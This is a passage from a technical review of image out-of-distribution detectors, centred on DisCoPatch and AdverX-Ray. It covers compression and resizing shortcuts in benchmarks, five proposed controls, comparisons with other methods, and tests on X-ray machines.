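Rajan and colleagues instead reconstructed each real photograph with the autoencoder of a latent diffusion model, then trained a classifier on the originals and the copies. Each copy has the same content, size and shape as its original. Making the copies also took about a tenth as much computation as generating images by full denoising. A detector trained on computer-drawn images and their reconstructions also worked on natural-looking photographs, which suggests that the subject of the pictures mattered little.

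Even these pairs weren't fully aligned. *Stay-Positive* (2025) reports that the detector trained on them classified images as real after they were compressed in WEBP, a common web format. The detector affected by cropping did the same, probably because in both cases the real training photographs had gone through lossy compression and the generated images hadn't.

Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, found another difference, in the spectrum. The VAEs from several versions of Stable Diffusion produced copies with more high-frequency content than the original photographs, probably because JPEG compression had removed some of it from the originals. A frequency-based detector caught 93% of the copies, but far fewer after Chen and colleagues deleted a narrow band of the highest frequencies. Their remedy has two steps after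 the reconstruction:

1. Replace the copy's highest-frequency components with those of the original.
2. Blend the two images pixel by pixel, with a random weight r:

$$x_{mix} = r\,x_{real} + (1-r)\,x_{copy}$$

A detector trained on these blends improved on earlier ones by 7.2 percentage points on images collected from the web.

Someone building an OOD detector can't adopt this recipe unchanged. Once content, size, compression and spectrum all match, the main thing left to learn is the decoder's traces, which a detector of AI-generated images needs but an OOD detector must not depend on. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) found that classifiers trained on one VAE's reconstructions recognised images from generators that use that VAE but struggled with other generators.

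In DisCoPatch, replacing the reconstructions' high frequencies would also restore some of the fine detail that they are supposed to lack.

### Test sets that give the answer away

Test images can contain shortcuts as well. *CSI* (2020), which introduces a detector based on comparing altered versions of images, has an appendix on two popular OOD sets for CIFAR-10. These are shrunken versions of LSUN and ImageNet, and a faulty resizing step had left artificial noise in both. To measure how much this noise gives away, the appendix uses a score that involves no neural network. The score starts from the squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

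$$TV(x) = \sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} (x_i-x_j)^2$$

It then flags images whose total is far above or below the training average. The row of pixels 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 from the section on frequency has a total of 1, and its blurred version has a total of 0.375. The table gives AUROC for this smoothness score and for CSI's trained detector.

| OOD set | Smoothness score | CSI's detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
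| LSUN, faulty resizing | 95.7% | 97.5% |
| LSUN, correct resizing | 44.1% | 90.3% |
| ImageNet, faulty resizing | 90.5% | 97.6% |
| ImageNet, correct resizing | 52.8% | 93.3% |

A smoothness score that adds up pixel differences worked almost as well as a trained detector on the faulty LSUN files. On the correctly resized sets, the score was no better than guessing, and the trained detector lost 4 to 7 points. The corrected sets also contain a new selection of photographs, so resizing may not explain the whole loss. Older results on shrunken LSUN therefore depend on which files the researchers used. The smoothness score takes minutes to compute and is worth running on any new benchmark before training a detector.

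Compression can be even easier to exploit. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) examined 250 real and 250 generated faces from one test collection. All the real files had the same JPEG quantisation table, a list of numbers in the file header that sets how coarsely JPEG rounds each frequency. All the generated files had a different one, so a program could separate the two classes by reading only the headers. Xu and colleagues describe a similar problem with DIRE, a detector that at first seemed robust. Its real images were JPEG files and its generated ones were PNG files, and it relied heavily on that difference.

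Differences in compression can also distort tests of robustness. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) describes a detector whose AUROC rose by 2.2 points under heavy JPEG compression, as if damaging the images made them easier to classify. Re-encoding every image at the same JPEG quality beforehand halved the rise to 1.1 points. Almost all of the remaining rise came from one generator, BigGAN, whose enlarged low-resolution images react unusually to compression.

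### DisCoPatch's results by corruption

DisCoPatch's main test of covariate shift is ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with 19 kinds of corruption at five severities. The average AUROC is 97.2%, but individual results vary considerably. The table shows a selection.

| Corruption | AUROC, mildest | AUROC, strongest | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.3% |
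| Gaussian blur | 98.3% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 4.5% |
| Contrast | 95.3% | 96.9% | 96.7% | 16.2% |
| Spatter | 93.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% | 17.9% |
| Brightness | 91.4% | 94.8% | 92.9% | 29.3% |
| JPEG compression | 83.6% | 78.1% | 81.8% | 54.7% |
| All 19 | 96.5% | 97.4% | 97.2% | 10.6% |

The detector's share of wrongly ranked pairs falls only slightly as severity increases, from 3.5% on the mildest corruptions to 2.6% on the strongest. For FDBD, a post-hoc score that Caetano and colleagues tested on the same corruptions, the share falls from 29.1% to 7.7%.

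A detector that responds to the damage should detect slight damage less reliably. DisCoPatch may be sensitive enough to detect even slight damage, which is plausible for noise. This is less plausible for brightness. Batch normalisation should cancel most of a uniform change in brightness, yet DisCoPatch already reaches an AUROC of 91.4% on the mildest change.

The detector does worst on JPEG compression, and its results get worse as the compression gets heavier, whereas AUROC rises steadily for seven of the eight rival models. The exception is SCALE, whose published scores for the mildest severity seem to include misplaced values from the strongest. One possible reason for the detector's weakness is that JPEG removes faint detail but adds sharp edges between its blocks, so the total amount of detail may stay close to normal. Another is that ImageNet's photographs are JPEG files, while the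 VAE's output is never JPEG-compressed. The discriminator may therefore have learned to treat compression traces as a sign of a real image, much as the detectors in *Stay-Positive* did with WEBP.

### Whether file handling adds to the score

The ID images for DisCoPatch came from a copy of ImageNet-1K already resized to 256 × 256 pixels. The corrupted photographs came from ImageNet-C's repository, and the near-OOD and far-OOD sets came from OpenOOD's. Caetano and colleagues resized all images to 256 × 256 before testing, but this wouldn't have changed the ID images. The ID and OOD images may therefore have gone through different resizing software and different rounds of compression.

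The discriminator could have learned to use such traces to tell real patches from generated ones, because every real patch in training had the traces of the resized copy and a VAE that loses fine detail probably can't reproduce them. If it did, an OOD image without those traces would score lower no matter what it shows or how slight its corruption is, which could help explain why severity matters so little.

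It could also help explain an odd result on new content. SSB-hard is the hardest of the five near-OOD and far-OOD sets for all eight rival models. But DisCoPatch has a higher AUROC on SSB-hard (95.8%) than on NINCO (94.3%) or the far-OOD set OpenImage-O (94.4%). If DisCoPatch relied mainly on content, its scores would probably rank these sets more like the rival models' scores do.

The JPEG results are evidence against a large effect. If a trace shared by all ImageNet-C files were enough for an AUROC above 90%, the compressed images should reach that level too, unless the extra compression hides the trace. Caetano and colleagues report no test of file handling, so an effect remains possible. A first step would be to check the size and JPEG quality of the ImageNet-C files as downloaded. If they are smaller than 256 × 256, for example, the resizing step enlarged them, whereas most photographs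 in the ID copy were presumably shrunk.

A detector that flags a change in file handling can be useful. A hospital, for example, might want to know that new software has started to compress its X-rays. But on a benchmark, the same response would wrongly count as success at detecting blur or unknown classes.

### Five controls

The controls below test for these shortcuts. The second and fifth need no retraining, so they are the cheapest to start with.

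1. **Give all images the same resizing and compression.** Go back to the original files, then crop, resize and save every ID and OOD image with the same software and settings. For ImageNet-C, this means applying the corruptions directly to the ID files and saving the clean and corrupted versions in the same lossless format. Retrain the detector and test it again. A sharp fall in AUROC would show that it had relied on file handling, as the smoothness score did on LSUN.

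If the originals are gone, matching the compression afterwards can partly make up for it. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026), for example, compresses generated images at JPEG quality 96 to reduce a known bias in a popular test set. Compressing every image again is less reliable, because existing JPEG files are then compressed twice. Xu and colleagues describe estimating the quality of the existing JPEG files and compressing only the other images to match. They consider collecting new raw images the only rigorous solution, but too expensive. A hospital that controls its own X-ray machine and storage may find raw images much easier to collect.

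2. **Process clean ID images like the OOD set.** Take held-out ID images and apply the OOD set's cropping, resizing and compression, but no corruption. Compare their scores with those of ordinary ID images. The AUROC should be about 50%, and anything much higher would show that processing alone gives the images away.

Suppose file handling alone gave an AUROC of 85%. By the bell-curve calculation from the section on VAEs, the two groups would then be 1.47 standard deviations apart. DisCoPatch's 91.4% for the mildest brightness change corresponds to 1.93. If the two effects simply add, brightness contributes only 0.46, and brightness alone would give an AUROC of about 63%.

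3. **Remove fine detail from both sets.** Blur the ID and OOD images equally, retrain, and test on unknown classes. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of two pixels keeps 45% of the amplitude at 0.1 cycles per pixel but less than 1% at 0.25, so large objects remain recognisable. If the AUROC drops to nearly 50%, the detector had probably relied on texture or file traces instead of the objects in the pictures. For noise and blur a drop is no sign of a shortcut, since the filter removes the evidence that the detector should use.

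A narrower filter is more informative for blur. Chen and colleagues began by deleting only the top 5% of the frequency range in each direction. If this ruins blur detection, the detector probably depends on a narrow trace, such as the upturn at the end of the spectrum, because blur itself affects a much wider range of frequencies.

4. **Swap the generator.** Train a second detector on the same ID images with negatives from a different generator, and run both detectors on the same real OOD images. The warning sign is a detector that recognises its own generator's images almost perfectly but whose results on real OOD images depend heavily on which generator supplied the negatives. Compare the spectra of the two sets of negatives first, since one generator may simply produce blurrier images and so teach more about blur.

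Testing the first detector on the second generator's images takes fewer resources, but the result is harder to interpret because a very good reconstruction may be so close to the ID data that accepting it is correct.

5. **Match the spectra of the ID and OOD images.** Compute the average power of each set at every frequency, P_ID and P_OOD. Then rescale the Fourier transform F of each OOD image and convert it back into a picture:

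$$F'(u,v) = F(u,v)\sqrt{\frac{P_{ID}(u,v)}{P_{OOD}(u,v)}}$$

Rescaling the OOD images to match the ID set's average power spectrum halves the amplitude at frequencies where the OOD set has four times the power. It doesn't move the wave patterns, so objects keep their outlines. If AUROC on an unknown-class set then falls to nearly 50%, the detector had been measuring how much detail the images contain, not what they show. The full two-dimensional average spectrum is better for this than a radial curve, which can hide a grid pattern.

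This control can't test the detection of blur, because matching the spectra largely reverses the blur. The rescaling may also push some pixels beyond black or white, and clipping them leaves new traces. An AUROC that stays high after matching is therefore weaker evidence than a drop.

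## How these detectors compare with other approaches

There are several alternatives to training a detector on generated images, and some are much easier to set up. Depending on the method, they require a trained classifier, a diffusion model, or a collection of real outliers.

### Scores from an existing classifier

The simplest post-hoc score is the classifier's highest class probability, known as the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* that MSP works because it is lower, on average, for OOD images. The energy score, which Dream-OOD also uses, combines the raw class scores instead.

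MSP and energy can rank images differently because MSP depends only on the differences between class scores, while energy also depends on how high the scores are. Suppose a classifier knows only huskies and wolves. A photograph of a wolf-like dog gets raw scores of 10 and 9, and an unfamiliar object gets 2 and −1. MSP is 73% for the dog and 95% for the object, so the object looks more normal. The negative energy is 10.3 for the dog and 2.0 for the object, so the dog correctly looks more normal.

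Activation-shaping methods change the classifier's features before computing the energy. ReAct caps large features. If a class score is the sum of three features, an ID image with features 2, 2, 2 scores 6 and an OOD image with 0, 0, 8 scores 8. With a cap of 2, the OOD image's score drops to 2 while the ID image's score stays at 6. ASH instead sets the weaker features in a late layer to zero and then usually adjusts the rest. SCALE, a later variant, keeps all the features and only rescales them.

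Zhang and colleagues tested these scores for the OpenOOD benchmark. The table gives AUROC.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet-1K, near-OOD | ImageNet-1K, far-OOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| ReAct | 87.1% | 90.4% | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

ASH is the best of the four on ImageNet-1K and by far the worst on CIFAR-10, so a good result on one data set is little evidence of how well a detector will do on another. The gains on ImageNet-1K are mostly in far-OOD detection. Changing the classifier's training can help more with near-OOD images. When Zhang and colleagues used a classifier trained with AugMix, which mixes altered copies of each image, ASH's near-OOD AUROC rose to 82.2%.

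### Reconstruction with diffusion models

A diffusion model can detect OOD images without generating any negatives. DDPM-OOD compares an image with a noised and denoised copy, like the diffusion method that Viviers and colleagues tested, but repeats this at several noise levels. LMD hides part of the image and has the model fill it in. In both methods, a large difference between the original and reconstructed images suggests that the original is OOD.

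In *EigenScore*, Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical argument that the ideal denoiser for ID images must have larger errors on OOD images than on ID images. Their premise is that, on any set of OOD images, this denoiser can't beat the ideal denoiser for that set. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the premise compares two denoisers on the same images, whereas a detector compares one denoiser's errors on different images.

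A denoiser trained on ID images can have a lower error on OOD images, as an example with a single pixel shows. Suppose the pixel's value has mean 0 and variance 4 in ID images, and we add noise with variance 1. The best denoiser multiplies the noisy value by 0.8 and has a mean squared error of 0.80. On OOD images where the pixel's variance is only 1, the same denoiser has an error of 0.68, although a denoiser made for those images would have an error of 0.50. This may be why Viviers and colleagues' diffusion method missed low contrast.

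EigenScore itself measures how uncertain the denoiser is. If D(x_t) is the ideal denoiser's output for a noisy image x_t with noise level σ_t, the spread of clean images that could have produced x_t is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x\,|\,x_t) = \sigma_t^2\,\frac{\partial D(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

EigenScore estimates the largest variances (the leading eigenvalues of the covariance) by shifting the noisy image slightly in a few directions and measuring how much the output changes. It adds up these variances and flags images with a high total.

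The table gives AUROC from Shoushtari and colleagues' experiments. DiffPath, which measures how a diffusion model's noise predictions change along the denoising path, used one model trained on faces for every test. The last column is the average over 12 pairs of data sets, excluding TinyImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 vs TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 vs TinyImageNet | Average of 12 pairs |
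| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DDPM-OOD | 61.8% | 57.0% | 46.2% | 45.7% | 81.7% |
| LMD | 60.1% | 59.2% | 56.9% | 55.8% | 77.1% |
| DiffPath | 55.4% | 99.3% | 47.5% | 99.5% | 78.4% |
| EigenScore | 88.4% | 97.3% | 65.2% | 88.8% | 86.9% |

DiffPath seems to rely on a shortcut, separating datasets by the source or resizing of their images rather than by what they show. It separates TinyImageNet from both CIFAR sets almost perfectly but is close to guessing between the two CIFAR sets. All three sets show everyday objects, but the CIFAR sets share a source, while the TinyImageNet photographs had to be shrunk to fit. EigenScore shows the same pattern, with a smaller gap.

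EigenScore's lead over DDPM-OOD also depends on tuning. The method's 86.9% score comes from settings chosen on validation data. When Shoushtari and colleagues used the same settings for every pair of datasets, EigenScore averaged 83.4%, and its AUROC was only 44.8% with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and faces as the OOD data.

These methods take a lot of computation. EigenScore passes each image through the denoiser 600 times per iteration (five noise levels, 20 random draws at each, three directions and two shifts per direction), and it needs a few iterations. Using five draws instead of 20 gave almost the same average (83.2%) and would cut this to 150 passes per iteration.

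*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) aims to extract more information from the same process. Its method, DISC, records reconstruction errors and histogram statistics at every noise level. For ordinary detection, it fits an isolation forest, a type of anomaly detector, to these measurements from ID images. Given labelled examples of several kinds of shift, a small network can also learn to identify the kind of shift in an image from the same measurements. This would help someone who wants to repair a camera that takes blurry images but send images of unknown objects to a person. DisCoPatch's single score doesn't distinguish between these cases.

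### Real outliers and outliers in feature space

Outlier exposure adds a second set of real images to the classifier's training. With p_k(x) for the probability of class k, y for the correct class and K classes, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{in}[-\log p_y(x)] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{out}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x)\Big]$$

The second term is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability on an outlier. It differs from the KL term in Lee and colleagues' GAN method only by the constant log K, so both methods train the classifier to behave the same way, but the GAN method uses generated images instead of real ones.

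Peng and colleagues describe two problems with real outliers. Images collected from the internet often include some that belong to the ID classes, and removing them by hand is expensive. The outliers also come from a different data set, so the classifier can learn to tell the two sets apart by image quality instead of content.

To address the first problem, they start with a mixed, unlabelled collection of images. After some initial training, they compare each unlabelled image's energy with those of the labelled images. They add images with clearly low energy to the ID set under their predicted class, treat those with clearly high energy as outliers, and leave the rest out of training. Because the collection also contains ID classes, the method no longer treats an image as an outlier just because it comes from another source.

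VOS and NPOS create outliers as feature vectors inside the classifier instead of generating images. VOS fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, samples points from it and keeps the least likely ones. It then trains the classifier to give these points a different energy from real features. NPOS makes no assumption about how each class's features are distributed. It finds training features that are far from their neighbours, adds noise to them and keeps the results that lie farthest out. Dream-OOD searches for its prompts in much the same way, then turns them into images.

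Generating outliers as features takes less computation than generating them as images because there are far fewer numbers. A ResNet-18, a small standard classifier, describes an image with 512 features, whereas a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. But feature outliers exist only near the end of the network, so they can't train the earlier layers to recognise blur or noise.

### DisCoPatch's results on ImageNet-1K

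Caetano and colleagues compared DisCoPatch with eight versions of six post-hoc methods. Besides ASH and SCALE, these are:

- NNGuide, which combines the classifier's energy with the similarity to the nearest training images.
- RankFeat, which removes the strongest component of the features.
- FDBD, which measures the distance to the boundaries between classes.
- MOODv2, which uses a large transformer pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images.

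The table gives AUROC, and the last column gives the time to process one image.

| Model | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-C | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MOODv2 | 85.0% | 92.7% | 99.6% | 94.3% | 97.4% | 70.5% | 19.3 ms |
| SCALE (ResNet-50) | 77.4% | 85.4% | 98.0% | 97.6% | 94.0% | 83.3% | 11.3 ms |
| NNGuide (RegNet) | 84.7% | 93.7% | 99.9% | 95.8% | 97.7% | 78.5% | 31.0 ms |
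| NNGuide (ResNet-50) | 71.5% | 80.5% | 96.9% | 90.4% | 92.4% | 78.6% | 11.1 ms |
| NNGuide (MobileNetV2) | 64.3% | 75.5% | 80.2% | 88.3% | 82.9% | 78.1% | 9.4 ms |
| RankFeat (ResNetv2-101) | 89.4% | 90.0% | 96.0% | 95.0% | 92.4% | 91.3% | 15.1 ms |
| ASH (ResNet-50) | 74.1% | 83.0% | 97.9% | 97.6% | 92.8% | 84.7% | 11.2 ms |
| FDBD (ResNet-50) | 68.4% | 81.4% | 97.6% | 98.0% | 91.7% | 82.2% | 11.2 ms |
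| DisCoPatch-64 | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.1% | 96.4% | 94.4% | 97.2% | 1.6 ms |

DisCoPatch averages 95.1% on the two near-OOD sets, SSB-hard and NINCO, followed by RankFeat at 89.7%. Most of the lead comes from SSB-hard, where DisCoPatch's FPR95 is 19.8% and RankFeat's is 47.9%. On NINCO, DisCoPatch barely leads NNGuide with RegNet in AUROC and has a worse FPR95.

On the three far-OOD sets, shown in the next three columns, DisCoPatch averages 96.6%, behind NNGuide's 97.8% and MOODv2's 97.1%. Its weakest far-OOD result is on OpenImage-O, where it accepts 29.7% of OOD images at the usual threshold, compared with 10.8% for NNGuide.

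On ImageNet-C, DisCoPatch leads RankFeat by 5.9 points of AUROC, and its FPR95 is 10.6% against 38.7%.

The version with group normalisation, described earlier, suggested that the negatives alone make a moderately good detector, but the version with instance normalisation suggests they make a better one. Instance normalisation rescales each channel within a single patch, so, like group normalisation, it shares no statistics between patches. With it, DisCoPatch still reaches 92.8% on near-OOD images, higher than every rival's average. It reaches 93.7% on far-OOD images and 86.2% on covariate shift, where it falls behind RankFeat. DisCoPatch therefore needs batch statistics to lead on covariate shift but not on near-OOD images.

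Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The abstract, in both the preprint and the conference version by Caetano and colleagues, gives 95.5% for covariate shift and 95.0% for near-OOD detection, but the results tables give 97.2% and 95.1%. The results for each corruption average 97.2%, so the abstract's figures probably come from an earlier draft. The tables give averages over five runs but don't show how much the runs varied.

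SCALE's scores on ImageNet-C also look wrong. At the mildest severity its average AUROC is 88.7%, compared with 73.6% for ASH and 70.9% for FDBD on the same kind of network. It then drops to 72.7% at the next severity. The likely cause is a copying error that moved the values by one cell. From frost onwards, the first value in each row would fit at the end of the row above. For Gaussian noise, for example, the printed sequence is 99.1, 66.8, 76.0, 87.7, 95.8. Moving the values back gives SCALE an average of about 71.5% at the mildest severity, in line with the others. Its overall average of 83.3% would hardly change, because nearly all the same numbers go into it. (ASH's AUROCs for fog are identical to its AUROCs for frost, which is probably another copying error, but one row in 19 can't change its average much.)

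### Why the comparison is unequal

The competing detectors were designed to find unknown classes rather than blurred images. MOODv2's 70.5% on ImageNet-C may be partly due to a network that tolerates corruption well. OpenOOD counts a blurry picture of a dog as in-distribution, so under its definition a high score on ImageNet-C would be a fault.

The calculation used for batches of images also gives a rough estimate of how DisCoPatch would perform under that definition. If its scores follow bell curves with equal spread, the corrupted images lie 2.70 standard deviations from the clean ones and the SSB-hard images 2.44. Corrupted photographs of known classes would then score slightly lower than clean photographs of unknown ones. With the corrupted images as ID and SSB-hard as OOD, the AUROC would be about 43%, so the score couldn't be used to accept blurry dogs while rejecting unknown animals.

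The competing methods also identify what is in an image, while DisCoPatch only detects whether the image is out of distribution. But they need class labels for training. DisCoPatch doesn't, which is an advantage for a factory or hospital with many images and few labels.

The choice of network matters as much as the choice of score. NNGuide's near-OOD average is 89.2% with RegNet, 76.0% with ResNet-50 and 69.9% with MobileNetV2. RankFeat varies even more. Zhang and colleagues got 51.0% on near-OOD and 53.9% on far-OOD images with a ResNet-50, about the same as guessing. Caetano and colleagues report 89.7% and 94.5% with a ResNetv2-101, though their ASH results are within half a point of OpenOOD's.

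All of this assumes that DisCoPatch's scores reflect image content and quality and not differences in file handling, which nobody has ruled out.

### How much faster DisCoPatch is

DisCoPatch takes 1.56 ms per image on an RTX 4070 graphics card. The fastest rival takes about six times as long, and the slowest about twenty times as long. Caetano and colleagues timed 1,000 images one at a time, which suits DisCoPatch particularly well.

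DisCoPatch's four convolutional layers need about 230 million multiplications per patch, or 14.7 billion for 64 patches, while a ResNet-50 needs about 4 billion for a 224 × 224 image. DisCoPatch's speed probably comes from the GPU processing all 64 patches at once and having only a few layers to run in sequence. MobileNetV2 supports this explanation, since it needs about 0.3 billion multiplications but still takes 9.4 ms. On a CPU, or with batches large enough for either model to keep the GPU busy, DisCoPatch could well be slower than a ResNet-50. Using 16 patches would cut DisCoPatch's multiplications to 3.7 billion and lower its near-OOD AUROC only to 94.3%.

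DisCoPatch's speed is a clear advantage only where the detector runs alone. If a classifier has to run anyway, a post-hoc score adds very little time. The four post-hoc methods on ResNet-50 each take between 11.10 and 11.27 ms in total, and the classifier presumably accounts for nearly all of that. Adding DisCoPatch to the same classifier would bring the total to about 12.7 ms.

### Independent results

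No outside group appears to have published a re-run of DisCoPatch. The closest substitute is OpenOOD's test of OpenGAN, which also keeps a GAN-style discriminator as its detector. Zhang and colleagues compared OpenGAN with VOS, NPOS and outlier exposure, using the same type of network for each. The table shows the AUROC for each method.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, near-OOD | ImageNet-200, near-OOD | ImageNet-200, far-OOD |
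| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy, no outliers | 87.6% | 80.9% | 82.5% | 90.9% |
| OpenGAN | 53.7% | 66.0% | 59.8% | 73.2% |
| VOS | 87.7% | 80.9% | 82.5% | 91.0% |
| NPOS | 89.8% | 78.4% | 79.4% | 94.5% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8% | 88.3% | 84.8% | 89.0% |

OpenGAN did far worse in OpenOOD's tests than in Kong and Ramanan's own, where most averages were above 90%. Much of the gap may come from how the checkpoint was chosen. Zhang and colleagues list Kong and Ramanan among those who tuned their methods on test images, whereas OpenOOD uses validation outliers from classes that don't appear in the test. OpenGAN was also unstable, and its AUROC on CIFAR-10's far-OOD sets had a standard deviation of 15.5 points over three runs.

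This is a reason to want an independent re-run of DisCoPatch, with several training runs and checkpoints chosen without the test set. It doesn't show that DisCoPatch would fail too, because its negatives, patches and normalisation are all different.

VOS made almost no difference, with near-OOD results within about 0.1 points of the plain energy score's on all three ID sets. NPOS helped on far-OOD images from ImageNet-200 but did worse than the energy score on two of the three near-OOD tests.

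Real outliers produced the largest near-OOD gains on the CIFAR sets, about 7 points on each. OpenOOD ensures that the training outliers and test images have no classes in common, but they can still come from the same source. For the CIFAR sets, the training outliers are ImageNet photographs, as are the images in TinyImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. The classifier could therefore have learned to recognise shrunken ImageNet photographs, which is the weakness that Peng and colleagues describe.

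ImageNet-200 is a fairer test because both the ID images and the training outliers come from ImageNet. Outlier exposure raised near-OOD AUROC on it by only 2.3 points and lowered far-OOD AUROC by 1.8.

Generated images can do better than this. SONA's edited photographs beat outlier exposure on both near-OOD and far-OOD images, and Dream-OOD had a lower FPR95 than real outliers, though not a higher AUROC. (Yoon and colleagues' figures for the energy score and outlier exposure match OpenOOD's, so they probably took them from there.) But the advantage comes from choosing what the negatives show, and some methods that invent outliers, such as VOS and OpenGAN, don't have it.

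None of these methods has an ImageNet-1K result in OpenOOD. VOS and NPOS needed more computing power than Zhang and colleagues had, OpenGAN would have needed substantial changes, and training outliers that didn't overlap with the test sets were hard to find. So there is no direct comparison between DisCoPatch and any other detector trained on outliers, real or generated.

Generated images could also help someone compare detectors without collecting a test set. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train a GAN to make images that look like the ID data but don't belong to any ID class. To measure whether an image fits a class, they use several classifiers and compute

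$$I = H\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\Big] - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H[p_t]$$

where p_t is the output of classifier t and H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If one classifier is certain of a cat and another of a dog, I is 0.69. If both say 50/50, I is zero. A high value therefore means that the classifiers disagree, which suggests that the image fits no known class. A second GAN makes images that look different but keep their class.

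Mukhoti and colleagues report that leading detectors did worse on these images than on standard benchmarks, but that models which did well on one also did well on the other. The test wouldn't be fair if it included a discriminator trained on generated negatives, because the discriminator might score well by recognising the GAN's artefacts without detecting anything odd about the content.

### The approaches side by side

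| Approach | Shift it catches | Data needed | Training cost | Running cost | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Post-hoc scores | Mainly unknown classes, strong corruption | Labelled ID images | None beyond the classifier | Almost none if a classifier already runs | Ranking of methods changes with the network and data |
| Diffusion reconstruction | Very different content, some noise and blur | ID images | A diffusion model | Often many passes per image | Simple or smooth images can have low errors |
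| Outlier exposure | Unknown classes | Labelled ID images, real outliers | Somewhat more than a classifier | That of a classifier | Can learn the outliers' source instead of their content |
| VOS and NPOS | Unknown classes | Labelled ID images | More than a classifier, too much for OpenOOD on ImageNet-1K | About that of a classifier | Little or inconsistent gain over the energy score |
| Negatives from text-to-image models | Unknown classes | Labelled ID images, a pretrained generator | About three times a classifier's for Dream-OOD | About that of a classifier | Needs a generator that knows the subject |
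| DisCoPatch | Blur, noise and other covariate shifts, unknown classes | ID images | About a day on one H100 | 1.56 ms per image on an RTX 4070 | No independent re-run, and one score for both kinds of shift |

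## Using the detector: X-ray machines, thresholds and false alarms

AdverX-Ray adapts DisCoPatch to check, before any diagnostic software runs, that an X-ray comes from the expected machine and settings. As in DisCoPatch, a VAE makes the negatives and the discriminator normalises each image's patches by their own statistics. The patches are larger, at 128 × 128 pixels. Caetano and colleagues leave out the outer 20% of the image on every side because chest X-rays often have black areas above the shoulders, or black bars that preserve the picture's proportions. This leaves 36% of the image, so a fault that shows only near the edge would go unnoticed.

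### Changed settings on one machine

The first test used the clock mentioned earlier and a Philips Azurion, an X-ray system for guiding operations. The ID images were ordinary exposures at a normal dose, with 110 cm between the X-ray source and the image sensor. For the OOD images, the team lowered the dose, shortened the distance to 90 cm, switched to fluoroscopy (continuous X-ray imaging, here with pulsed radiation), or combined these changes. The table gives AUROC, with results for DDPM-OOD in the diffusion column.

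| Change from the ID setting | VAE | Diffusion | GLOW | AdverX-Ray |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low dose | 69.7% | 86.4% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| 90 cm | 96.1% | 88.5% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| Low dose, 90 cm | 88.9% | 84.2% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Fluoroscopy | 91.3% | 89.3% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Fluoroscopy, low dose, 90 cm | 98.1% | 96.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Reported average | 88.8% | 89.0% | 97.6% | 100.0% |

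AdverX-Ray's five scores actually average 99.9%. Average FPR95 is 0.0% for AdverX-Ray, 8.7% for GLOW, 25.0% for the VAE and 69.4% for the diffusion method.

GLOW's good result probably depends on the kind of shift. A lower dose generally makes an X-ray grainier, and noise lowers the likelihood that a flow assigns to an image. Scoring GLOW by typicality instead gave an average AUROC of 16.7%. The gradient-based score failed in a similar way on noisy photographs in Viviers and colleagues' tests.

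Every image in this test shows the same clock, so the discriminator could learn in great detail how that clock normally looks. Patients differ in size, build and position, which could easily hide a slight change in noise. Changing the distance may also change how large the clock appears, in which case the detector is responding partly to the clock's size rather than to image quality. The team had no images from a faulty machine, so we don't know how the detector would respond to a real fault. A failing sensor might produce stripes or dead spots, which don't look much like the effects of a lower dose.

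### X-rays from other machines

The second test used chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients from a medical image bank in the Valencia region of Spain. Caetano and colleagues grouped the X-rays by machine model, which gave 29 groups, and used each of the five largest in turn as the ID data. They trained on 70% of that group's images and tested on the other 30%. The OOD images came from the other 28 groups. To balance the test, they drew a random OOD sample ten times and averaged the results.

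The table gives AUROC, with AdverX-Ray's results for three different numbers of patches per image. The standard version uses 64.

| ID machine | Images | VAE | GLOW | 16 patches | 64 patches | 512 patches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Siemens FD-X | 507 | 49.7% | 31.4% | 92.7% | 96.3% | 96.6% |
| Konica Minolta 0862 | 418 | 30.6% | 34.2% | 95.3% | 96.3% | 96.5% |
| Philips DigitalDiagnost | 357 | 38.8% | 18.9% | 94.7% | 96.1% | 96.5% |
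| GE Thunder Platform | 306 | 98.6% | 88.1% | 86.0% | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| GMM Accord DR | 276 | 62.3% | 90.6% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Average | | 56.0% | 52.7% | 93.6% | 96.2% | 96.7% |

AdverX-Ray's average FPR95 with 64 patches is 19.7%, against 81.5% for the VAE and 95.2% for GLOW.

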